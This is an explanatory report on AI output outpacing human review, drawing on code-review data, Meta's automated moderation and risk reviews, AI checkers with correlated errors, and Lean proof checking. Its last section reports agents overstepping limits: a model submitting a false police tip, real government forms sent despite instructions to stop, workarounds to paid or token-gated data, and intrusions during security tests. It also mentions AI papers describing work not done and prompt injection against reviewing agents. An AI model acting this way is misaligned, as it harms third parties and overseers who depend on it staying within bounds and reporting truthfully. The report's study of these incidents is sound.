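In June 2025 the chief technology officer of an unnamed mid-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within twelve months by using AI. The measure was merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses the company's records from January 2024 to April 2026, which cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests.

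Developers who adopted AI early were already producing far more than their coworkers, so comparing users with non-users would have overstated AI's effect. He and colleagues instead measured how each developer's output changed after they started using AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Because developers started at different times, this helps separate the effect of AI from events that affected everyone, such as holidays.

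When developers started using AI, their output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing with use. The average developer's monthly pull requests rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The size of AI's effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using it and how much to use it. Estimates of the average effect range from about 14% to 42%, depending on the method.

The evidence on review is weaker, because it mostly compares one company before and after the change. Total pull requests grew to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times. The load per reviewer therefore doubled, and the company relied increasingly on automated review:

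| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review that includes a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review grew more than their share did, because total volume also grew. For every 100 pull requests before, there were later about 310, and the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, nine times as many.

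The remaining human reviews also seem to have become less thorough. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. If reviewers had read the extra pull requests as closely as the earlier ones, they would probably have written more comments, unless the automated reviewer had already raised the same points. Still, an approval without comment doesn't prove carelessness, because a reviewer can read a change closely and find nothing to say.

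The company became faster in early 2026 by sending fewer changes through careful review, where the queue had formed. The waiting time that marked the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose to about 66 hours in 2025, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a written human comment, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge.

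### Why the revert rate stayed steady

When a merged change causes trouble, developers can undo it with another pull request, called a revert. Reverts fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. That share should have risen if weaker review had let many more bad changes through.

Automated review may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, or the company may have let its safest changes skip human review. Human review may also have been catching too few errors for a partial loss to be noticeable. If every human review caught 60% of the errors in a pull request, the fall in coverage from 89% to 68% would let 27% more errors escape per pull request. If only reviews with a written comment caught anything, the increase would be 14%, because most errors were already escaping. These figures assume that nothing else changed. With 3.1 times as many pull requests, though, total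 escaped errors would more than triple in both cases.

Reverts are also an incomplete measure of quality. Somebody has to notice a fault before reverting the change that caused it, and developers often write a fix instead. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, AI had increased each developer's bug fixes 2.6 times, all pull requests 1.8 times and reverts 1.4 times. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired old faults or new ones. Part of the increase may also come from their use of titles to classify the work, since AI tools write more regular titles than people do.

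He and colleagues also checked whether developers soon had to repair AI-written code. In the seven days after an AI-written change was merged, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after other changes. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature, so the extra bug fixes seem to reflect more activity overall rather than a need to clean up mistakes.

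A week or two is too short to reveal many serious faults. A missing permission check may go unexploited for years, and code that is hard to understand causes trouble only when a developer has to change it. The share of pull requests written by AI rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of the AI-written code was less than six months old when the data ended. He and colleagues treat the steady rates as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say they can't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

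### Review load at other software organisations

In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a developer survey with 239 valid responses, 77.8% said they had more pull requests to review since AI-written ones became common in their projects, and 57.7% called the increase moderate or significant.

The added review work may be hardest on teams that still require people to check every line of AI code. LeadDev's *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026) reports that 38% of survey respondents with this rule spend more time on review than before. In the same survey, 29% of respondents said reviews took longer with AI, 24% said they saved time and 47% saw no change. The difference between 38% and 29% is modest, and the two figures may come from differently worded questions.

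*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks review coverage in open-source AI projects run by 224 organisations. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share barely changed. The rate for pull requests with signs of AI use was typically about 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removed the gap, which suggests that a few very productive people account for it.

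Among contributors whom the paper calls fleet operators (presumably people who run many coding agents at once), the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024, before agents were in use, to below 30%. Their work already received less review than average before the drop. An organisation that tracks only its average coverage could easily miss a group like this.

The survey data in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) don't support the idea that AI review removes the difficulty of handling too many pull requests. But the paper's interviews suggest that teams adopt AI review because they have too many, so these teams may look more overloaded than others even if the tools help.

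Much of the extra code also never becomes a finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. At the top of that range, each release involves about 2.2 times as much coding activity as before, so reviewers would need more than twice as much time per release to check all of it as thoroughly as they used to.

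### Meta's risk reviews

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, is the fullest public example of a company that cut staff as it gave more work to AI. Many of the affected staff had been reviewing posts and product plans made by people rather than AI output. But once an AI system makes those judgments, someone needs to check them, and the people with the most experience making them may be gone.

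Until 2025, people carried out almost all of Meta's reviews of whether a new feature could violate users' privacy, harm children or spread false content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* cites internal documents showing a plan to automate up to 90% of these reviews. Under the new process, a product team fills in a questionnaire and usually receives an instant decision from an AI system, which lists the risks and what the team must do about them. The team then confirms that it has met the requirements. A person reviews the project only in some cases, such as when it involves a new kind of risk or the team asks for more feedback.

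Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the decisions its systems made without human assessment. But the documents showed that it was considering automation in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

If people review only a tenth of the projects, it matters a great deal whether that tenth includes the most dangerous ones. At Meta, product teams now largely choose which projects people review. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, pointed out that most product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that Meta judges product teams partly on how quickly they launch. Krieger saw room to streamline the reviews but expected their quality to suffer if Meta went too far. NPR reported on the change while Meta was still introducing it, when it was too early to measure what the new process missed.

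### Meta's content moderation

In March 2026 Meta announced that it would use more advanced AI to enforce its content rules and rely less on outside vendors (Meta, 2026). Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture as one of the companies that had supplied human moderators. Meta said it would switch to the new systems once they consistently performed better than its existing methods, and that people would continue to make the most critical decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Meta did not say how many contract workers it would cut, according to Engadget's *Meta will move away from human content moderators*.

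On 25 November The Guardian published interviews with Meta employees who thought the change was going badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. They described "skeleton teams" and said the AI misunderstood nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Users also found it harder to get a wrong decision corrected. One employee had tried to contact certain teams about a problem and found that they no longer existed.

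A handful of anonymous employees are in a good position to know whether anyone is left to correct the AI's mistakes. But they can't show how often it is wrong, and they may judge it harshly because their colleagues have lost their jobs.

Meta replied that, in its latest tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than people on average and found 10% more real violations. Infobae notes that the published accounts don't explain how Meta ran the tests, what it counted as a mistake or which languages it included. An average could improve even if decisions in less common languages got worse, which is what the employees feared. The published accounts also don't identify who decided the correct answer for each test post.

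Even if the figure is right, the total number of mistakes could rise. If it means 13% fewer mistakes per decision, an AI that makes over 15% more decisions than people did will make more mistakes overall. The test also compares AI with people, but the employees are complaining that there are too few people to correct the AI. Meta says users can appeal, so it would also help to know what share of appeals a person reads and how many of those decisions the person reverses.

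In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, calls Meta's new moderation models promising because they can work at a scale people can't match and spare moderators from seeing some of the worst material. But it also asks Meta to collect more data on how the models perform, publish the findings and accept independent oversight.

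### Conflicting figures about Meta's moderation

The Financial Times reported in 2026 that language models had taken over about half of the moderation requests that people used to handle at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says this happened in 2025, while heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) cites the same Financial Times report but gives no year. Both articles say that Meta wants AI to handle about nine in ten requests for some types of content by the end of 2026.

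The earlier date has some support, because NPR reported in 2025 that Meta was already using language models to clear posts without human review when it was highly confident they were harmless. But Meta's March 2026 announcement describes only early tests of its more advanced systems. It's safer to say that AI had taken over about half of the requests by the time of the 2026 report.

The size of the team cuts is also unclear. Both reports say that some teams were cut to half their former size, but Harrison Dupré writes that others kept two thirds of their staff, while Infobae writes that Meta reduced others to a third. A team of 30 could therefore have 20 people left or 10. If its workload stayed the same, each person would have 1.5 times as much work with 20 people and three times as much with 10.

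Repro Uncensored, a group that monitors online censorship, recorded 657 account takedowns and other restrictions across all platforms between January and June 2026. A subheading in Infobae's article attributes all 657 to Meta, but the article's text gives the correct figure of 514 for Meta's platforms, compared with 210 in all of 2025. The monthly rate on Meta's platforms was therefore about 4.9 times as high as in 2025, whereas using 657 would give 6.3 times.

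Infobae also notes that these are only the incidents one organisation could document, and that they don't show that each decision was wrong or made by AI. More people may also have learned where to report a takedown. Of the 296 cases where the user was known to have appealed, the organisation had a record of a reply in only 98, and it's unclear whether a person wrote any of those replies.

### Project OT and Meta's engineers

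Meta also planned to use AI to shrink its engineering and product teams. Paul (2026), in the Reuters investigation *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI*, reports that the plan was called Project OT, short for Organization Transformation. Executives considered making some teams up to 60% smaller by dismissing people, moving others to new units, closing vacant posts and pushing out staff they considered poor performers. Meta confirmed that the plan existed but said it had never intended to dismiss 60% of its whole workforce.

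Meta had planned one round of job cuts for May and another for November, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called off planning for the second on the night of 19 May. The next day, Meta cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its staff, and it moved another 7,000 people into AI roles that week, according to The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%*. TechSpot reports that some engineering units had shrunk by as much as 30% by the end of May through layoffs and transfers.

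Internal figures that Reuters obtained show large changes from a year earlier:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Code changes to internal platforms and infrastructure | +220% |
| New or upgraded features that reached users | +36% |
| Major technical and security incidents | +40% |
| Time employees spent responding to incidents | +70% |

Meta declined to comment on these figures. If they cover similar periods and parts of the company, they can support different conclusions. Code changes grew to 3.2 times their earlier number and incidents to 1.4 times, so incidents per code change fell by more than half, and an engineer could reasonably say that each change had become safer. But users benefit from features, and incidents per feature stayed about the same. Employees also spent about 21% more time on each incident, perhaps because incidents had become more serious or harder to understand, or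 because the people who knew the systems best had left.

The figures don't show whether a shortage of reviewers caused the extra incidents. In March, infrastructure teams had warned of reliability problems, and an internal post in April said that AI agents without enough oversight were taking "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Both warnings came before the May layoffs, so the layoffs can't explain the first problems, though they could have made later ones worse.

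From May onwards, too much changed at once to separate the causes. Gergely writes in *The Pulse*, a newsletter for software engineers, that Meta's infrastructure and product teams lost 20% to 30% of their engineers to AI training work at about the same time as the layoffs, including people with critical knowledge of their systems. Morale fell, some units reorganised into very small teams, and the volume of AI-written code was rising. Gergely links this period to a series of outages and to the takeover of Instagram accounts through an AI support tool, but the timing alone doesn't prove that staffing was responsible. A comparison of teams that lost many engineers with teams that lost few but used AI about as much could help, but Meta hasn't published one.

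Small teams also have more trouble covering absences and on-call duty, which the staffing arithmetic at the start of this section leaves out. Meta planned for three to five people to do the work of 10 to 20. If one person is ill, a team of four loses a quarter of its reviewing time, while a team of 16 loses about 6%. Gergely also estimates that a team needs at least six engineers to share on-call duty, so that one of them is always ready to respond to a failure.

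### Counting reviewer jobs elsewhere

It's hard to tell from job figures how many reviewers other industries have lost, because counts of software testers, editors, translators and insurance claims handlers don't separate people who check AI output from people who do the work themselves. If an agency starts translating documents with AI and keeps only some of its translators to correct the drafts, the number of translators falls even though the number of people reviewing AI output has risen from zero.

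Layoff figures can also miss the first reviewers to lose their work. At Meta, the change initially affects outside firms whose contracts the company doesn't renew, heise online reports. Those firms' moderators were never on Meta's payroll, so the 10% cut doesn't include them. Unfilled posts are even less visible, because nobody announces them as a layoff. The Swedish payments company Klarna, for example, stopped hiring in late 2023 and shrank as people left, according to Fortune (2025).

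Klarna is also well known for changing its mind. It handed customer service to a chatbot, then hired people again in 2025, and its chief executive admitted underestimating what the company stood to lose, according to Clubic's *Project OT*. This suggests that a company can lose more than it expects by replacing people with AI, but it doesn't show how many errors a reviewer would have prevented. The new staff seem to have been hired to help customers themselves, and Clubic doesn't mention anyone checking the chatbot's answers.

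## Can other AI systems do the checking?

A company short of reviewers can have a second AI system check the first system's output. The second system costs little, can read every output and doesn't get tired. At the company that doubled its output, AI review had already overtaken human review. Whether AI can replace human reviewers depends on how many errors it catches and whether it misses the same ones as the system it is checking.

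### The argument that human code review is redundant

*The End of Code Review* (2026) makes the strongest case for replacing human reviewers. In it, Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argues that coding agents can do everything companies want from code review: find defects, enforce standards, spread knowledge and keep a team aware of how its code is changing. A person usually reads only the changed lines, while an agent can also read the complete files, their history and their tests, then write a fix and try it out.

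Monperrus calls the usual compromise, in which AI writes the code and a person must approve it, a dead end. People can't keep up with the volume, so they approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. Review also takes 10% to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations. Monperrus expects the errors that only a person would catch to become rarer. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code, and have agents request human review when their confidence is low.

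The paper presents no new data. Its evidence that AI reviewers match human ones comes from two studies published in 2022 and 2023, before today's coding agents existed. It also lists a direct comparison of agents and people on known defects as future research, so its central claim remains untested.

The criticism of human review is more convincing, since people missed more than half of the errors in several of the experiments described earlier. But those results don't show that an AI reviewer would catch more. Monperrus's alternative still has a person approve a summary of what the agents agreed on, and people could approve summaries as carelessly as they approve code.

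Monperrus acknowledges two other weaknesses. An attacker can hide instructions in a pull request that tell the reviewing agent to approve it, which wouldn't work on a person. A model may also overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make. His main remedy for missed defects is to require several agents, ideally based on different models, to agree, but this works well only if the agents miss different defects.

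### Faster reviews in open-source projects

In *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) studied 1.02 million reviewed pull requests from 207 open-source projects. They divided each project's history into three periods: before any generative AI reviewer took part, after the first language-model reviewer arrived, and after the first AI agent arrived. They then grouped the projects by how quickly they adopted these tools.

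| Projects | Days to a decision per 1,000 lines, before AI | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual adopters (46%) | 8.5 | 6.0 |
| Rapid adopters of agents (32%) | 10.4 | 5.9 |
| Rapid adopters of earlier language models (22%) | 5.4 | 5.3 (no significant change) |

Zhong and colleagues looked for six warning signs of poor quality, such as very large changes and missing explanations. They found at least one in 69% to 76% of pull requests reviewed only by people, and in 78% to 94% of those where AI took part in the review.

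This difference is weak evidence about whether more defects got through. It comes mainly from the sign "review buddies", which applies when the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. An AI account that comments on every pull request will meet that condition automatically. The other signs did not follow the same pattern, and the study didn't count defects.

The gains in speed are also hard to interpret. The study divides review time by the size of the change, and agents tended to review larger changes, which can make review look faster per line. People may also have read less. In reviews that an agent started or several agents shared, the agents took over the inspection in 75% to 95% of cases, and a person then typically added one short comment. One reviewer wrote, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me", and the project merged the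 change.

Some changes get no visible human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined pull requests that agents wrote for popular projects. Of the 12,975 that received a review, agents alone reviewed 59%, people alone 10%, and both together 31%. Maintainers may have read some pull requests without leaving a comment.

### How many planted errors do AI reviewers catch?

Tests on scientific papers provide better evidence on detection, because researchers can plant errors and count how many a model finds. Alharbi (2026), in *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, planted 145 errors in 55 papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference. For example, a number in the abstract might contradict a table, or a conclusion might be the opposite of what the results showed. A careful reader could detect each error from the paper alone.

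Two models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, reviewed the papers and caught 12.1% of the errors. When Alharbi added one sentence telling them to cross-check numbers, figures and references, they caught 22.2%. An organisation can make the same change for free, but even with it the models missed more than three quarters of the errors.

The models were also poor judges of quality. When given only the text, they gave every group of unaltered papers an average score between 7.0 and 7.2 out of 10, including the papers that human reviewers had clearly rejected with an average of 3.4. Half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

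Alharbi did not ask people to find the same errors, so the study doesn't show whether human reviewers would have done better. Both models are open-weight and were well behind the best available by 2026. Pixtral-Large also proposed the errors and judged whether the reviews had found them, although a human check of 63 of its judgments confirmed 92% of them.

Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) got much better results with a newer model in *To Err Is Human*. Their checker uses GPT-5 to list possible mistakes in a paper, then uses it again to remove false alarms. They planted 90 errors in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them on average.

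They also ran it on 2,500 published papers that had passed human peer review. It reported an average of 4.7 mistakes per paper, at a cost of less than $0.50 each. The researchers checked 316 of the reported mistakes, from 60 papers, and confirmed 263 (83.2%). Most of the mistakes were minor, but in one paper an invalid step undermined three of the four main theoretical results.

The checker finds errors that people miss. The study doesn't show how many errors people catch that the checker misses, because referees and authors had already dealt with those before publication. The researchers themselves verified the reports, and they chose papers where the checker had reported at least one potentially serious mistake, so the 83.2% may not apply to papers in general. Even at that rate, someone who acts on the reports has to identify nearly one false alarm per paper. Bianchi and colleagues recommend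 using the checker alongside human reviewers.

The difference between 12% and 60% doesn't measure progress between models, because the errors, papers and instructions also differed. Stronger models than GPT-5 now exist, including GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) compares it with another recent model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. These newer models would probably catch more of the errors than the models in either study, but finding out how many more would require a new test.

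### When two checkers miss the same errors

Suppose two checkers each miss 30% of errors. If their misses are independent, they both miss 30% of 30%, or 9%. But if they tend to overlook the same errors, the share that both miss is higher:

joint miss rate = m² + ρm(1 − m)

Here m is the share of errors each checker misses alone, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 when they miss errors independently and 1 when they miss exactly the same ones. The table applies the formula to a batch of letters with 50 errors, of which one checker alone would miss 15.

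| Correlation (ρ) | Both miss | Errors that escape, out of 50 | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 4.5 | 70% |
| 0.25 | 14.3% | 7.1 | 52.5% |
| 0.5 | 19.5% | 9.8 | 35% |
| 1 | 30% | 15 | 0% |

Two checkers' misses can be correlated even if the checkers share no training data and never communicate. Suppose half of the errors are easy and each checker misses 5% of them, while each misses 55% of the hard half. Each checker then misses 30% overall. Even if they work independently on every error, they both miss the same 15% or so of errors, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.3. The same would apply to a person and an AI system that find the same errors hard.

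Alharbi's two models shared some weaknesses but not others. With the ordinary instructions, neither caught any of the errors that reversed a trend, so using both was no better than using one. Pixtral-Large caught 36% of contradictory numbers from the text alone and Qwen caught 1%, so adding Pixtral-Large to Qwen would have caught far more of them.

Several studies measure how often models give the same wrong answers to test questions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from over 350 models. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company made more similar errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Using a checker from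 another company may therefore help less as models improve.

The overlap was even greater in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). On average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right. If a person had reviewed every question on which the models disagreed, wrong answers would have gone unreviewed on at most 1.6% of the questions. But with 15 models, there would be many disagreements to review.

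Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, report a weaker overlap in errors. They tested 38 models, including GPT-5.6, on ten benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the overlap expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, pairs of models averaged about 0.14. The average was 0.17 for pairs with the most similar writing patterns and 0.09 for those with the least similar, so an organisation could use writing samples to help choose a second model. The overall average is low partly because the calculation treats agreement on a wrong answer as chance when most models tend to give that answer. An organisation would still want to count those errors, because adding another model won't catch them.

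In a small test of 46 hard science questions, *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that all four models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, were wrong on six. Confidence didn't help much in spotting errors, because the models often gave the same wrong answer when asked repeatedly.

These figures measure whether models give the same wrong answer, so they can't be used directly in the formula as ρ, which measures whether two checkers overlook the same error in somebody else's work. An organisation can estimate ρ by giving both checkers the same seeded errors and counting how many both miss.

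Human reviewers add less when their misses are correlated with the AI checker's. The organisation in the previous section produces 24 errors a day, and its 12 reviewers read a random half of its output. They catch 60% of the errors they read, so 16.8 escape. If the organisation adds an AI checker that reads everything and also catches 60%, 6.7 errors escape when the misses are independent and 8.2 when the correlation is 0.5. With the AI checker alone, 9.6 escape, the same as with 24 human reviewers and no AI.

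On these assumptions, the AI checker is well worth adding even if it misses many of the same errors as the reviewers. Dismissing the 12 people once it is in place would let through between 1.4 and 2.9 more errors a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on the consequences of those errors. The example also assumes that someone correctly handles everything the checker reports.

### Checkers that favour their own work

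An AI checker may accept an error because it would have made the same one. Kim and colleagues tested this by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. The judging model overrated models that were less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it shared the mistake. It also underrated more accurate models, because it sometimes marked their right answers as wrong. A weaker model checking a stronger one could therefore cause unnecessary corrections as well as miss errors.

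Models may also favour their own work when there is no answer key, which could lead them to approve work that a person would send back. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains how the research group Epoch AI tests models on tasks from its own work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and grades them by the standards it applies to people. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in a second round in November 2026, none of six recent models met the standard on any task.

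A Carnegie Mellon experiment shows how hard this bias can be to identify. Inc. Russia reports that nine AI systems each wrote papers on 15 scientific problems, and that GPT-6 Astra judged all 135. It found breaches of scientific integrity in 114 of them, most often because a system described work it hadn't done. GPT-6 Astra's own papers did best, with 11 of 15 free of breaches. It may have been the best system, or it may have been more lenient with familiar work. Human scientists agreed with its judgments of scientific quality only about two thirds of the time. To separate these explanations, people or an unrelated model would have to grade the same papers without knowing which system wrote them.

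### Tests and proof checkers

A program can catch some errors that don't take judgment to find. It can compare the numbers in a paper with the experiment's logs, look up whether a legal case exists, or run code and check the result against a known correct one. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* describes a project in which 936 AI agents carried out research and criticised each other's studies. Running the code and data revealed flaws that AI reviewers had missed when they read only the text.

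A mathematical proof covers every case, including those that no one thought to test, and a proof checker can confirm that the proof is valid. The best-known proof checker is Lean, a programming language in which people or AI models write proofs as code. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the basic rules of logic and from results already proved.

This method can check work that is much too long for people to read. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that, with Claude, he had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the non-profit that develops Lean ran the code through its checker and said the next day that it had "full confidence" in the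 proof.

Lean can also have bugs, but it works so differently from a language model that the two are unlikely to make the same mistake. Programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so mathematicians can check a proof with more than one of them. This is close to the independent second checker in the formula.

OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows the difference such a check makes. An unreleased model produced them after attempting roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs.

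The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 more manuscripts. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that the company found the problems in an internal audit. Lean would have rejected the invalid step if someone had translated the argument containing the sign error into code.

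For the rest, mathematicians have to read the papers. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his field and thought seven were relevant, but only one of those seven had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the 722 to be correct or fixable but thinks some of those without Lean proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. Alex Townsend of Cornell thought OpenAI should have released the checked manuscripts first. Mathematicians could then have studied what the results meant before having to look for mistakes.

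### Does the proof or test say what people meant?

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement written in the code, but not that this is the statement people care about. For the Riemann hypothesis, someone has to check that the code defines the zeta function correctly, states the conjecture in its usual form and adds no unproved assumptions. This is far less work than reading 17 million lines, because the statement is short.

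Two other results from OpenAI show why people still have to do the checking. In September the company published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid motion, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the Lean code doesn't correspond to the proof in the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Even so, checking the code doesn't verify the proof in the paper.

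The other case concerns Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics. OpenAI said its result included a proof that the theory exists, which is part of a $1 million prize problem. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a blog post on Columbia University's mathematics site, says that the Lean code proves existence only in a weak sense. Under the official problem description, this kind of existence doesn't count unless the proof also establishes further properties of the theory. On this account, the disagreement is about what the theorem means, which no proof checker can settle.

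The same issue arises outside mathematics. According to Mehta's *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*, engineers use formal verification, the general name for this kind of proof, on chip designs, and French researchers have used it to find bugs in software that calculates family benefits. A proof can show that benefits software follows a set of formal rules, but someone who understands the law still has to check that those rules match it, including in unusual family situations that the programmers may not have considered.

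Ordinary tests need the same scrutiny, particularly when the AI system that wrote the code also wrote the tests. If it misunderstood the request, it can make the same mistake in both, and the code will pass. A clinic could automatically check that every dose in a letter also appears in the transcript. This would catch "50 mg" where the doctor said "500 mg", but it would miss the error in a letter that told the patient to start taking 500 mg when the doctor said to stop.

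## What harm follows when nobody notices an error?

A letter that tells a patient to start a drug the doctor wanted stopped does no harm while it waits for review. If nobody notices the mistake, the harm depends on where the letter goes and how long it takes someone to find out. The patient may take the drug, and the next doctor may copy the mistake into another record. If the fault lies in a widely used model, other clinics may be sending similar letters. An agent can act before anyone has read its output, so there may be no time to catch the error first.

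### Agents that act before anyone reads

On 18 July 2026 an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. It was running an automated test in which it made up example tasks on randomly chosen webpages and carried them out. The tip said the sender remembered seeing someone "matching the description" near a street named on the page. The page described no suspect, according to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The model's instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything or submitting anything destructive, but The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* reports that they did not forbid submitting forms.

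*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them. The tip did little damage because a filter marked it as spam and no investigator received it. Officials did not explain why the filter caught it, so it's hard to say whether it would catch another false tip.

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. The police called the "two-month delay" in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, but the delay was 81 days, or nearly three months. Anthropic did not know what its model had done for the first 72 of those days, so faster reporting could have shortened the delay by at most nine days.

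Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes other cases from the same period, some on US government websites. An unreleased model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form, but it submitted the real form when the copy failed to load or when it accidentally closed the copy. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted the form several times because it expected one more confirmation page. Other models worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.

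Anthropic says the cases it has found so far had "minimal real-world impact". That seems fair for the tip, and the police found no sign of unauthorised access to their systems. But Anthropic is responsible for these cases, and its judgement doesn't cover any it hasn't found. Mint's *Anthropic's AI agents go rogue* reports that an expert cited by Reuters suspects leading AI companies have had other incidents that they have not detected or disclosed. The police objection holds even if the impact was minimal, because the city could not look for further false tips until it knew about the first.

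Time to detection matters because an agent can repeat a mistake until someone stops it:

wrong actions before detection = actions per day × share that are wrong × days until detection

An agent that takes 200 actions a day and gets 0.5% of them wrong makes one wrong action a day, or 60 in 60 days. Finding the fault within a week would limit the total to 7. Without faster detection, the developer would have to cut the error rate to about 0.06% to get the same result.

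More reviewers can shorten the delay. Suppose a reviewer reads a random 10 of the 200 actions each day and recognises 60% of the wrong ones among them. The reviewer has a 3% chance of catching a wrong action each day and will need about 33 days, on average, to catch the first. A second reviewer who reads another 10 would reduce this to about 17 days. Both figures assume that someone stops the agent after the first catch.

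For the Philadelphia tip, one person approving submissions would have been better than several people reading logs. An automated test wrote the tip as if it came from a witness, so anyone who knew the source would have seen that it was false. Software that blocked form submissions would have stopped the tip without a reviewer. The block needs to be in the software because, in the other Haiku 4.5 case, the model submitted the form despite an instruction to stop.

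Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can show that its safeguards are reliable. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that new detection and blocking tools stopped all the reported cases in testing. This is encouraging, but Anthropic already knew about those cases, and future ones may look different.

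Between July and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed more serious incidents, in which their models entered other organisations' real systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) dates the earliest of its first three cases to April, and the company found all three on 24 July. It reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. Anthropic says that checking the test machines' internet access beforehand, monitoring the logs in real time, or reviewing the transcripts more thoroughly could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely. More reviewers would probably have helped with the logs and transcripts, but one person would have been enough to check the internet access.

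AI customer support agents can also do damage before anyone reviews their work. In June 2026, around the time of the staffing cuts described earlier, attackers took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support agent. A reviewer who reads the support conversation the next day can help the owner recover the account, but can't undo what the intruder has already read or posted. Extra reviewers would prevent a takeover only if they confirmed who was asking before the agent changed anything. Software that required reliable proof of identity could do much of that checking.

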